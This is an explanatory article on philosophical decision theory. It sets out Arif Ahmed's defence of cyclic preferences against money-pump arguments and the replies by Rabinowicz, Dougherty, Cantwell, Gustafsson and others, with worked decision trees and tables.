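# Arif Ahmed's defence of cyclic preferences against money pumps

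## Cyclic preferences and the money pump that foresight does not stop

Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In "Exploiting Cyclic Preference" (*Mind*, 2017), the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends such preferences. He asks whether someone can get a person who has them to pay for what she could have kept for free, even when she sees the whole series of offers in advance. He argues that she can avoid this, and he proposes a way of making choices in sequence that protects her. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he writes that many people probably have cyclic preferences and that recent work had revived an old objection to them.

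Decision theorists have long used money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what she could have kept for free. Decision theorists also use money pumps to support expected utility theory more broadly. In that theory, a rational agent ranks prospects by their expected utility. A prospect is a sure outcome or a probability distribution over outcomes, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A numerical ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the theory excludes cyclic preferences.

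PhilArchive's list of Ahmed's references includes three papers that present newer money pumps: Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) and a 2003 paper by John Cantwell. Rabinowicz devised his pump in 1997. It works against agents who think ahead, and much of the later debate starts from it.

### How preferences come to run in a circle

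Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an everyday example of cyclic preferences. Let A, B and C be cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. A drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. She prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference, to keep her intake down, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A. Her preferences form a cycle even though she has an ordinary reason for each one.

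Cyclic preferences can also come from majority rule over several criteria. Suppose someone compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever option does better on at least two of them. The options rank A, B, C on the first criterion; B, C, A on the second; and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on the first and third criteria, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. The majorities can be much larger. Rabinowicz describes a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which each option beats the next one around the circle on ninety-nine criteria.

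Cyclic preferences can arise even without the majority rule, which ignores how much better an option is on a given criterion and which Rabinowicz himself calls problematic. He borrows an example from George Schumm in which three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer cannot tell close shades apart. Comparing the boxes in pairs, he notices only that the second has a nicer blue ball than the first, the third a nicer green ball than the second, and the first a nicer red ball than the third. He never has to weigh one colour against another. He needs only the innocuous principle of preferring a box that is better in one respect and, as far as he can see, equal in the rest.

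### What a strict preference is worth

A money pump requires the agent to pay, so let A− be A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. In the coffee case, A− might be the one-lump cup with a penny paid for it.

Gustafsson argues that there is such a payment because anyone who strictly prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to have A rather than B. Without this assumption, the agent could defeat every pump by preferring never to pay for anything, an escape for which Gustafsson cites an earlier work of Ahmed's. The payment can be a certain loss in anything the agent cares about, not just money. If she cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin, the exploiter can instead ask for a small chance of losing one, though the exploitation is then only probable.

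Since the agent prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to the slightly worse A−. Writing ≻ for "is strictly preferred to", her preferences are then:

C ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A−

The agent keeps these preferences throughout. An agent could escape a pump by changing her preferences halfway, but as Gustafsson points out, having to give up cyclic preferences to escape is no defence of having them.

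### The Standard Money Pump

The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers her C in exchange for A. If she accepts, he offers her B for C, and if she accepts that too, he offers her A− for B. A refusal at any point ends the series. The decision tree therefore has three choice nodes, the points at which she must choose whether to trade.

The first case is an agent who starts with A and treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would ever make. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, so she trades A for C, C for B, and B for A−. She now has A minus a payment, though she could have kept A by refusing the first trade. If the cycle repeats often enough, she loses everything. The trader need not be malicious. In Dougherty's version, he is an ice-cream seller who tells his customer exactly what he is doing and who, Dougherty suggests, might be a kindly old man who wants people to have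 the ice cream they prefer.

This argument works only on an agent who does not look ahead. Hiding the exploiter's plans from her would not improve it. Someone who knows more than she does can take her money however rational she is, so such a loss is no evidence against her preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore require that the agent know the whole sequence of offers beforehand and that the exploiter have no information she lacks.

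An agent who knows the sequence can use backward induction, also known as sophisticated choice: she predicts her later choices and then chooses now in light of them. In the Standard Money Pump, she first considers node 3, where she would choose A− over B. Trading C for B at node 2 would therefore get her A−, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse. At node 1, then, trading gets her C and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C, so she trades once, refuses the next offer, and ends up with C without having paid anything.

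Rabinowicz shows that the same holds for any pump of this design, whatever the number of options and rounds. An agent who uses backward induction never ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. She can always keep her original holding by refusing the first offer, and she correctly foresees where accepting it would lead, so she accepts only if she prefers that result.

The method assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. When she works out what she would do at node 3, she therefore compares only A− and B, and it makes no difference that she once held A and might have kept it. Advocates of resolute choice, for instance, reject this principle and hold that an agent may adopt a plan at the start and carry it out even where her preferences at a later node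 favour departing from it. In the Standard Money Pump, though, foresight is enough to protect the agent without such resolve. The view that foresight defeats money pumps had become common by the 1990s, and Rabinowicz himself had argued for it in 1995.

### An exploiter who repeats his offers

His later pump changes one feature of the set-up by making the exploiter persistent. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. There are three rounds, whatever the agent does. In Rabinowicz's original version, each trade costs a small sum. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz simplify it so that only the trade from B to A− costs anything. The node numbers here follow theirs.

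| Node | How the agent gets there | She holds | Offer | Final result if she trades | Final result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A | C | A− | B |
| 2 | Trades at 1 | C | B | A− | B |
| 3 | Refuses at 1 | A | C | B | C |
| 4 | Trades at 1 and 2 | B | A− | A− | B |
| 5 | Trades at 1, refuses at 2 | C | B | B | C |
| 6 | Refuses at 1, trades at 3 | C | B | B | C |
| 7 | Refuses at 1 and 3 | A | C | C | A |

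The last two columns show what she ends up with if she chooses by backward induction at every later node. Nodes 4 to 7 are final, so she takes what she prefers there. She trades B for A− at node 4, C for B at nodes 5 and 6, and A for C at node 7.

One round earlier, she trades at both nodes. At node 2, trading leads to node 4 and so to A−, while refusing leads to node 5 and so to B, and she prefers A− to B. At node 3, trading leads to node 6 and so to B, while refusing leads to node 7 and so to C, and she prefers B to C.

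That leaves node 1. If she trades, she goes on to node 2, then node 4, and ends with A−. If she refuses, she goes on to node 3, then node 6, and ends with B. She prefers A− to B, so she trades. She makes all three trades knowing how they will end, and pays for the A she had at the start.

In the Standard Money Pump she could keep A with one refusal. Here she would have to refuse three times, and she can foresee that at node 7, holding A and offered C, she would take C. So her choice at node 1 is between A− and B, not between A− and A. A settled view about which option she would pick from the full set would not help her either, even though it would presumably rule out A−. As Rabinowicz observes, every offer in the pump is a choice between two things, and her pairwise preferences are enough to take her through the cycle.

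He also proves that the result does not depend on there being three options or three rounds. In the last round the agent trades, because she prefers what the exploiter offers and no further offers will follow. Now suppose that, whatever she does in some earlier round, she will trade in all *m* rounds after it. If she trades in that round, she moves *m* + 1 steps around the circle in total, and if she refuses, she moves *m*. Trading therefore leaves her one place further on, which she prefers, because she prefers each option to the one before it. So she trades in that round as well, and by the same reasoning in every round before it. The proof requires only that the payments never grow large enough to reverse her preferences.

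### Trusting oneself after a mistake

A well-known objection to backward induction applies to this pump in particular. The agent reaches node 3 only by refusing the first offer, and if backward induction is the right account of rational choice, that refusal was irrational. Having seen herself choose irrationally, she may have no reason to be confident that she will choose rationally at node 6 or node 7. Without that confidence, she no longer knows what trading or refusing at node 3 would get her, and the reasoning that led back to node 1 fails. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that those who analyse her situation may also wonder whether she would go on choosing rationally, since irrational choices might become a bad habit.

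Gustafsson sharpens the point with a consistent set of predictions that would stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects to end up with C if she trades at node 1. She would then have to turn down B at both node 2 and node 5, and at least the refusal at node 5 would clearly be a mistake. Suppose she also expects to end up with B if she refuses at node 1. She prefers B to C, so she ought to refuse. Trading at node 1 would therefore be irrational, and she predicts mistakes only after that irrational move. To dismiss these predictions, a defender of the pump has to assume that a rational agent would keep choosing rationally, and trusting herself to do so, even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson finds it implausible that rationality demands this.

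The same complaint does not apply to the Standard Money Pump. An agent who reasons by backward induction can reach every node in it except the last, and what she should do at the last node does not depend on any prediction about herself.

In 2000 Rabinowicz thought the objection was manageable for short pumps. An agent who starts out firmly convinced of her own rationality could treat one wrong move as an isolated error and expect no more of them. That seems true of many people, and one refusal is weak evidence of a general failing. But it does less to defend the argument, which needs every rational agent with cyclic preferences to react this way, and Gustafsson's predictions describe one who does not. Rabinowicz later gave the objection more weight, and he and Gustafsson designed their 2020 Upfront Money Pump to avoid it. The objection still influences work in the field. Elga and Gustafsson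 (2026) have built a money pump against ambiguity aversion, roughly a preference for known over unknown chances, and they list as one of its advantages that it does not assume agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

### Exploitable, but irrational?

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the traditional money-pump argument conflates. The first, which he calls Exploitability, is that an exploiter can use an agent with cyclic preferences as a money pump. The second, Irrationality, is that this vulnerability shows her preferences to be irrational. He accepts Exploitability, even for agents with foresight, but doubts Irrationality.

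His reason is that we can assess an attitude by its grounds as well as by its consequences. The coffee drinker and the buyer of ornaments have grounds for their preferences, and they still have them even if a persistent trader could make them pay. He draws a parallel with beliefs, in which a woman has reason to think that someone may brainwash her into being too sceptical about some claim H. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance that her probability for H will drop to 1/2, and that if it does, H will in fact be 3/4 likely. A bookmaker sells her two bets, both of which she now considers fair. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her probability for H drops to 1/2. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a full refund if her probability does not drop. If her probability does not drop, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. If it does, she gains 4 on the first bet but is then willing to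 sell the second back for 10, which loses her 5 on that bet and 1 overall.

Even though she can see this coming, her foresight does not protect her if the bookmaker adds a tiny reward for each bet and will make his later offer whatever she does today. Yet her beliefs are sensible for someone who expects to be brainwashed. Rabinowicz argues that if she is both exploitable and rational, someone with cyclic preferences may be too.

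He sees that the comparison is weak because the woman expects her judgement to deteriorate, whereas the agent in the money pump expects to have the same preferences she has now. So he adds a second argument, about what rationality can require of a person at a given moment. A resolute agent, who picks an acceptable result at the start and sticks to the plan that leads to it, would escape the pump, provided she finds some result acceptable among them all. Rabinowicz agrees that such self-control is good to have. But he denies that rationality requires it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the beliefs, values and powers of self-control the agent has when she makes it. He compares the agent to a married couple with shared assets. Of three options, the wife ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* last, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader who deals with each in turn can pump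 the couple, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or does anything irrational.

Brian Hedden gives a similar defence, which compares the agent at different times to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two rational people end up with a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson replies that the players get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the agent in a money pump wants the same things at every node and knows what she has already done, so one would expect her to be able to coordinate with herself. This reply also counts against the comparison with the married couple, who lose money only because they disagree. It does not affect Rabinowicz's first argument, which rests on the grounds for the preferences and not on a comparison between one person and several.

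In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) uses the distinction to argue that the money pump supports a conditional recommendation, to avoid cyclic preferences if one is going to make decisions one at a time. A money pump works only against agents who decide on each offer separately, when it comes. Someone who made one decision about the whole package would not accept all three trades, because she could calculate that refusing them all would leave her with the same thing for less money. But deciding everything at once is often burdensome, and over longer periods it may take more self-control than a person has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) leave open whether exploitability shows any irrationality at all.

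Rabinowicz accepts that the pump works but questions what it proves. Ahmed disputes that it works, at least against an agent who follows a rule called self-regulation instead of backward induction.

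## Ahmed's rule of self-regulation and how it blocks the pumps

An agent who follows self-regulation avoids, where she can, any option from which her own later choices might lead to a result she would now reject. In Gustafsson's more exact statement, the rule forbids an option if some rationally permitted sequence of later choices would lead from it to a prospect that she would not have picked in a direct choice between the prospects of all available plans. The rule applies only if she has another option from which no such sequence is possible. Gustafsson notes that Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden suggested a similar idea in 2001.

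To apply the rule at a choice node, the agent lists every result she could still reach, including those she knows she will not choose later. She then identifies the acceptable results, which are those she would be willing to pick if she could simply take one. She predicts her later choices and rejects any option that might lead to an unacceptable result, provided that another option is safe. The term "safe" comes from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), where an option is safe if an agent who keeps following the rule will end up with something she finds permissible now.

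An agent using backward induction compares only the results she expects to get, while self-regulation also requires her to check each of those results against every result she could still reach.

### Choosing among options that cycle

The rule presupposes that the agent can say which results she would pick from the whole list, and it is not obvious that she can if her preferences are cyclic. The usual standard permits an option only if she prefers no other available option to it. Among A, A−, B and C, no option meets this standard.

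Gustafsson therefore uses the uncovered-choice rule, which he takes from Thomas Schwartz. The rule excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some available option Y both to X and to every option she likes less than X.

| Option | What beats it | What it beats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A−, B | Permitted, because C does not beat B |
| A− | A, C | B | Excluded, because A beats both A− and B |
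| B | A, A− | C | Permitted, because neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | B | A, A− | Permitted, because B beats neither A nor A− |

So she may pick A, B or C, but not A−. The defence depends on this choice of rule. Schwartz proposed a different rule in 1970, which permits the options in any smallest group that nothing outside it beats. Here the only such group contains all four options, because each loses to another, so that rule permits A−. An agent who combined Schwartz's rule with self-regulation would have no reason to avoid A−.

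The uncovered-choice rule is also not enough without foresight. Gustafsson considers a naive agent, who picks an acceptable result and starts on a plan to reach it without asking whether she will carry the plan out. In the Standard Money Pump, she may aim for B and make the first two trades. She then holds B and is offered A−, with A no longer available, and she takes A−.

### The repeated-offers pump

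In Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers, self-regulation changes only the agent's first choice. At every later node she trades, just as she would if she reasoned by backward induction.

If she accepts the first trade, she reaches node 2, where she can still get A−, B or C. With A gone, those three form an ordinary cycle and all of them are acceptable, so the rule does not stop her from trading again. If she refuses the first trade, she reaches node 3, where she can still get A, B or C, all of which are acceptable.

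At node 1 the agent can still reach all four results, so A− is unacceptable. She refuses the first trade because accepting it may lead to A−, while refusing it cannot, since the exploiter offers A− only at node 4. She then trades A for C and C for B, and ends with B without having paid anything.

She has kept her money but ended up with B, even though she foresaw at node 1 that accepting would get her A−, which she prefers. She has also given up A, which she prefers to B and would have paid a little to get back. Kosonen also points out that the rule can favour an option leading to B over one leading to A−, even though the agent prefers A−.

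A defender of the rule can answer part of this. An agent with cyclic preferences will prefer some other available option to whatever she ends up with, so her preferring A to B is no special objection to B. But this does not fully explain why she should pass over A−, which she would actually have got by choosing differently at node 1.

### Dougherty's Deluxe Money Pump

The repeated-offers pump depends on the agent's trust in her own later rationality. Dougherty designed his Deluxe Money Pump to work without that trust. His customer, Jones, has one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she would pay a little to get strawberry instead of vanilla. The seller announces three trades: strawberry for vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Because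 Jones already has all three flavours, she can accept or refuse each trade independently of the others, which gives eight possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
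| 4 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 5 | Accept | Refuse | Accept | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 7 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Suppose Jones is going to accept the second and third trades. Her choice about the first trade is then between outcomes 1 and 2, which differ only in that outcome 1 gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and some money. She prefers outcome 1. Outcomes 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 differ in the same way, so she prefers to accept the first trade whatever she does later, which makes accepting the dominant option. By parallel comparisons, accepting is also dominant in the second and third trades. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with the ice cream she started with but less money. She can foresee this loss, but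 it gives her no reason to refuse any particular trade.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that Jones's preferences between flavours do not depend on how much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that his argument does not work against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once they hold two or more, although he finds such preferences irrational too. The second is that the agent can hold the things in the cycle side by side in this way.

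The other assumption is that her choices do not influence later ones. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she would be choosing between outcomes 1 and 8, and she should refuse. To rule this out, Dougherty supposes that her choices leave her preferences unchanged and that she decides each trade solely on those preferences, whether or not she reasons well. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that one choice may still damage her rationality at the next, and that an irrational agent might turn down a trade just because she prefers to accept it. Dougherty thus avoids assuming that Jones will choose rationally later, but he still needs an assumption about how her choices affect one another.

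Self-regulation counts against the first trade here even if both assumptions hold. Outcome 1 is unacceptable under the uncovered-choice rule because of outcome 8, in which Jones has the same ice cream and all her money. She prefers outcome 1 only to outcomes 2, 3 and 5, and she also prefers outcome 8 to each of those. If she accepts the first trade, she can foresee going on to outcome 1. If she refuses it, she can foresee ending with outcome 2, and she pays nothing whatever happens next because only the first trade costs money.

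Self-regulation therefore requires Jones to refuse the trade if outcome 2 is acceptable. Whether outcome 2 is acceptable depends on how she compares bundles that differ by more than one pint, which Dougherty's assumptions leave open. The drawback of self-regulation is also easier to see here than in Rabinowicz's pump, because Jones would be refusing a trade that she prefers to make no matter what she does afterwards.

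### Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump

John Cantwell's pump also does without backward induction. It uses a cheaper version of every option, so that the agent has these preferences:

A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ A

At the first node she picks one of three routes. The first leads to a choice between A− and B, the second between B− and C, and the third between C− and A. On each route she prefers the option that includes a payment, so she ends up with A−, B− or C−. She could have had the same thing without the payment by taking a different route.

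Self-regulation does not prevent this here. She would not pick A− from the full set of six results, because A beats it and everything it beats, and the same goes for B− and C−. But every route leads to one of these three results, so none of her options is safe and the rule does not forbid any of them.

Ahmed replies that the set-up does not work as a way of exploiting anyone. Suppose the agent starts with A. The exploiter cannot count on her to take the route that ends in A−, and if she takes another, he has to hand over B or C to collect his small payment, which may be worth less to him than what he gives up. She may also end up with C−, which she prefers to the A she began with. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz accept this reply. They see no clear sense in which anyone exploits her or profits at her expense.

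Gustafsson argues that passing up a sure benefit is not by itself a sign of irrationality, in reply to the objection that it is bad enough for an agent to pay for something she could have had free, whether or not anyone profits. Suppose someone offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. She may stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a little extra. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so even an agent whose preferences are beyond reproach must pass up a sure benefit. This supports Ahmed's reply to Cantwell, but that reply depends on what counts as exploitation, not on self-regulation.

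The rule can also fail to help when chance is involved. Rabinowicz notes that Ahmed only shows how self-regulation protects agents with cyclic preferences, and that it is unclear whether it can also protect agents who violate Independence. This axiom of expected utility theory requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Kosonen tries an extension in which the agent judges whole plans instead of final outcomes.

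In the test case, the agent holds a ticket with some chance of a good prize, and she can pay a small fee to rule out further offers. If she doesn't pay and the ticket wins, she will be offered a swap of the prize for a gamble on a much better one, and she knows she would accept. Yet beforehand she would rather pay the fee than hold a ticket that leads to that gamble. She would most like to keep the ticket, pay nothing and refuse the swap, but she foresees that she won't refuse it. Paying and not paying therefore each lead to a plan she would not choose from all three, so Kosonen's version of the rule forbids neither and allows her to pay.

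### Resolute choice

A resolute agent escapes the repeated-offers pump by sticking to a plan to refuse every offer, even at node 7, where she prefers C to A. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might do this and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

On the simplest account, she acts against her preference. Gustafsson objects that this would be irrational, because her preference at node 7 already reflects everything she cares about. A defender might reply that sticking to the plan still gets her something better than she would have had without it, but that comparison is no longer relevant at node 7, where the alternative to keeping A is C.

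Adopting the plan might instead change the agent. If it changes her preferences, she escapes the pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences. If it makes her unable to depart from the plan, it does more than plans ordinarily do, since people can usually break their plans. Gustafsson argues that in either case, changing or binding herself would be an extra option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and should appear in the decision tree. One could then attach a cost to this option high enough to make her reject it, and she would face the original pump again.

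Or she might care about being steadfast. Some advocates of resolute choice treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that it belongs among her overall preferences, which are what expected utility theory is about. Others count keeping or breaking the plan as part of the result, so that at node 7 she chooses between keeping A as planned and getting C by breaking the plan. Gustafsson doubts that a rational agent would care about this difference. Her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at node 7, and having adopted it gives her no new reason to follow it.

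An example from Mark Machina seems to show that what might have happened can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either child. When the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she had no preference between the children before the toss. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that a child getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. So the example does not show that she should give weight to parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach.

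On the remaining, more modest account, the agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. It does not help here, because at node 7 she prefers to depart from her plan.

Most of these objections do not apply to self-regulation, which Kosonen describes as forward-looking. On Ahmed's view, as Kosonen reports it, an agent whose present choices determine her later options should choose now so that her later choices lead to something she finds acceptable, given what is available now. She has no past plan to follow. In the repeated-offers pump, if she accepted the first trade and reached node 4, she would take A− over B without regard to the A she could have kept. Which results are acceptable at a node depends only on what she can still reach from it, so the rule is compatible with decision-tree separability. This also limits how much the rule can help her, since she ends with B when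 a resolute agent would keep A.

The objection that the agent acts against her preferences is harder to answer, though it now applies at node 1 instead of node 7. There she chooses the course leading to B over the one leading to A−, even though she prefers A−. Under the uncovered-choice rule, A− is unacceptable only because A is also available, but she already knows that she will trade A away.

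## Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's replies

### The Upfront Money Pump

In the pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020, the exploiter needs only one trade to take the agent's money. She starts with A, and he first offers her A− for it, which amounts to asking her to pay for nothing. If she refuses, he offers her B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. The offers end as soon as she accepts one.

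| Node | She holds | Offer | Final result if she trades | Final result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | A− | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | A |

The last column shows what she ends up with if she reasons by backward induction. At node 3 she would take C, which she prefers to A. Refusing B at node 2 would therefore get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B. At node 1 she is therefore choosing between A− and B. She prefers A−, so she pays at once, although she could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

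The loss can be large. Suppose she prefers each option to the next one in the cycle even when the preferred option costs a cent more. The exploiter can then open by offering her A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers B, then C, then A again, and so on, each for a cent less than the last, ending with C for one cent. Reasoning backward from that last offer, she finds every offer better than what she would get by refusing it. So she accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for what she already had. This version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, has more than a hundred million possible offers, but the exploiter only has to make the first.

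The pump works only on agents who think ahead. An agent who treated each offer as the last would refuse A− and B, because she prefers A to both, and then take C without paying. Gustafsson notes in the abstract of a later paper, listed on PhilArchive, that the Upfront Money Pump works on agents who use backward induction but not on myopic or naive ones, while the reverse is true of the Standard Money Pump. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) restates the 2020 pump and complains that philosophers have been slow to accept that foresight is no defence, citing recent books in which they still treat it as one.

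### Why the pump needs so little trust

The Upfront Money Pump is what Rabinowicz calls a BI-terminating problem, meaning that every move backward induction prescribes ends the sequence. An old objection to backward induction is that it requires an agent to trust her own rationality even after she has chosen irrationally. But in a BI-terminating problem, one can defend the same choices by assuming only that the agent chooses rationally, and trusts herself to do so, at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice.

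Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this for the Upfront Money Pump by contradiction. Suppose she could reach node 3 without choosing irrationally. She would take C there, and she would know this at node 2. Refusing B at node 2 would then get her C, which she likes less than B, so the refusal would be irrational. But she can reach node 3 only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose that refusing A− at node 1 is rational. If she refuses, she reaches node 2 still rational and still trusting her own rationality. The first half of the proof showed that refusing B at node 2 would be irrational, so she takes B. At node 1 she can foresee that refusing A− will get her B. She prefers A− to B, so refusing A− is irrational after all. Rationality therefore requires her to pay.

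Paying might also be irrational, in which case the agent would go wrong whatever she did. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that one can consistently suppose that paying is rational. They say that if she expects to take B after refusing, accepting A− is "obviously rational", because she prefers A− to B.

No such proof is available for the repeated-offers pump, because accepting the first trade leads to further choices, and she can expect to choose wrongly in them without contradiction. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting the first offer gets her A− and nothing more happens, so she doesn't need to predict how she would behave after a mistake.

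In 2001 Rabinowicz described a BI-terminating series in which an agent with cyclic preferences keeps A and passes up A with some extra money. He held then, and again in 2014, that exploiting her would require a more complicated set-up. The 2020 pump disproves this by reversing his example, with a cost at the first offer instead of a bonus at the last.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use similarly weak assumptions in their pump against ambiguity aversion. They show that an ambiguity-averse agent will sometimes prefer one act to another even though she knows that learning the answer to some question would reverse her preference, whatever the answer. They also show that she will then pay to avoid learning it.

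### Does the proof bind a self-regulator?

An agent who follows Ahmed's uncovered-choice rule doesn't pay. At node 1 she can still reach A, A−, B and C, and the rule forbids only A−. Accepting the first offer gets her A−, while refusing it can lead only to A, B or C, so she refuses. At node 2 she can still reach A, B and C, all of which the rule allows. She takes B because she expects to take C if she waits.

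Gustafsson agrees that the agent avoids paying but calls this the main problem with the defence. The proof that she should pay applies to her too, since she prefers A− to B and knows she will get B if she refuses. If the proof is sound, she avoids exploitation by choosing irrationally. He adds that the same objection applies to self-regulation in every pump he uses to argue for expected utility theory.

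Gustafsson reports two answers from Ahmed to this kind of objection. One is that even if backward induction shows self-regulating agents with cyclic preferences to be irrational, nobody exploits them. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to his question, which is whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. He is right about that, but Ahmed's answer still matters to anyone who wants to know whether people with cyclic preferences will lose their money, and the traditional argument got much of its force from the claim that they would.

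In his other answer, Ahmed challenges the proof itself. He suggests that an agent should take her later choices as given and choose an option whose result she would pick from the results of all available sequences of choices. By that standard she should refuse A−, since she would pick B but not A− from the full list. Gustafsson objects that this assumes the point at issue, because it is basically self-regulation again.

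The same charge applies to the proof. It concludes that refusing is irrational because the agent prefers A− to B and expects B if she refuses. A self-regulator accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because she could still reach A too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the inference obvious, and for most agents it is, but it presupposes that an agent should compare only the results she expects, which Ahmed denies.

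One can try to break the tie by replacing everything after the first refusal with B. The agent then chooses between A− and B, and even a self-regulator takes A−. Yet she expects the same results as before, so it seems odd that she now chooses differently. Her defender can point out that agents with cyclic preferences already choose this way in single choices. Such an agent picks A− when offered only A− and B, yet when offered all four options she may pick B but not A−. If the presence of A can rightly affect a single choice, it might rightly affect a sequence of choices too.

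The comparison is imperfect, though, because in a single choice among the four she can take A, whereas at node 1 she knows she won't end up with it.

But Gustafsson's case also depends on A, because if the agent could not have kept A, she does not pay for something she could have kept. Some critics, including Lara Buchak, argue that keeping A isn't available to her in the relevant sense, because at node 1 she cannot make her later self refuse the other trades. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing her preferences, not her choice at node 1, which seems rational given those preferences. She cannot secure A because her preferences are cyclic. Kosonen gives the same reply for money pumps in general, arguing that what counts is that the agent could have kept the thing for free if she had had other preferences. This explains how A can be relevant to judging her preferences but not to making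 her choice. It doesn't show that a self-regulator is wrong to consider A when she chooses.

Gustafsson also argues, briefly, against Ahmed that an agent who satisfies expected utility theory can follow both Ahmed's suggestion and backward induction, because for her they never conflict. He develops the same thought in reply to Johanna Thoma, who argues that money-pump arguments mix two standards, one on which an agent should aim at what she most prefers at each moment and another on which she should do well by her preferences over what was open to her at the start. Gustafsson sees no harm in accepting both. He says a money pump is supposed to reveal when an agent's preferences force her to violate one of them.

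This is a better argument than the charge of circularity because it doesn't require Ahmed's standard to be false. But a conflict between two standards may equally show that one of them is mistaken. The conflict counts against cyclic preferences only if both standards are compelling on other grounds, and a self-regulator doubts that backward induction is compelling.

She might try to avoid the conflict by describing the results more finely. Perhaps she prefers A− to B, but prefers B to getting A− when she could have kept A. Refusing the first offer would then fit her preferences. Gustafsson answers that if people could divide results up as they liked, any sequence of choices would count as rational. He therefore treats two results as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference here. Ahmed's rule doesn't need the finer description,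 since it changes which options she may take without changing her preferences.

### The Self-Regulation Money Pump

Gustafsson also tries to exploit the self-regulator by her own rule. To do this he takes a second small payment off each option, writing A−− for A with two payments taken off, and supposes that her preferences still form a cycle:

A ≻ A− ≻ A−− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ B−− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ C−− ≻ A

He then considers three gambles that depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

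| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G1− | A− | B− | C− |
| G2 | C−− | A−− | B−− |

The agent starts with G1, and the exploiter offers her G1− for it. If she accepts, the offers end. If she refuses, she waits to see which event occurs, and he then offers her what G2 would have given her in exchange for what G1 has given her. He offers C−− for A in event 1, A−− for B in event 2, and B−− for C in event 3. She prefers what he offers in each case, so she will always trade, and refusing G1− therefore gets her G2.

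Gustafsson argues that the agent prefers G1 to G1−, and G1− to G2. She would then pick neither G1− nor G2 from the full set, because she prefers G1 to both. But every choice she can make at node 1 leads to G1− or G2, so she has no safe option and self-regulation forbids neither choice. She therefore follows her preference for G1− over G2 and pays for a gamble she could have kept for free. This problem is also BI-terminating, so she needs no more trust in her own rationality than in the Upfront Money Pump.

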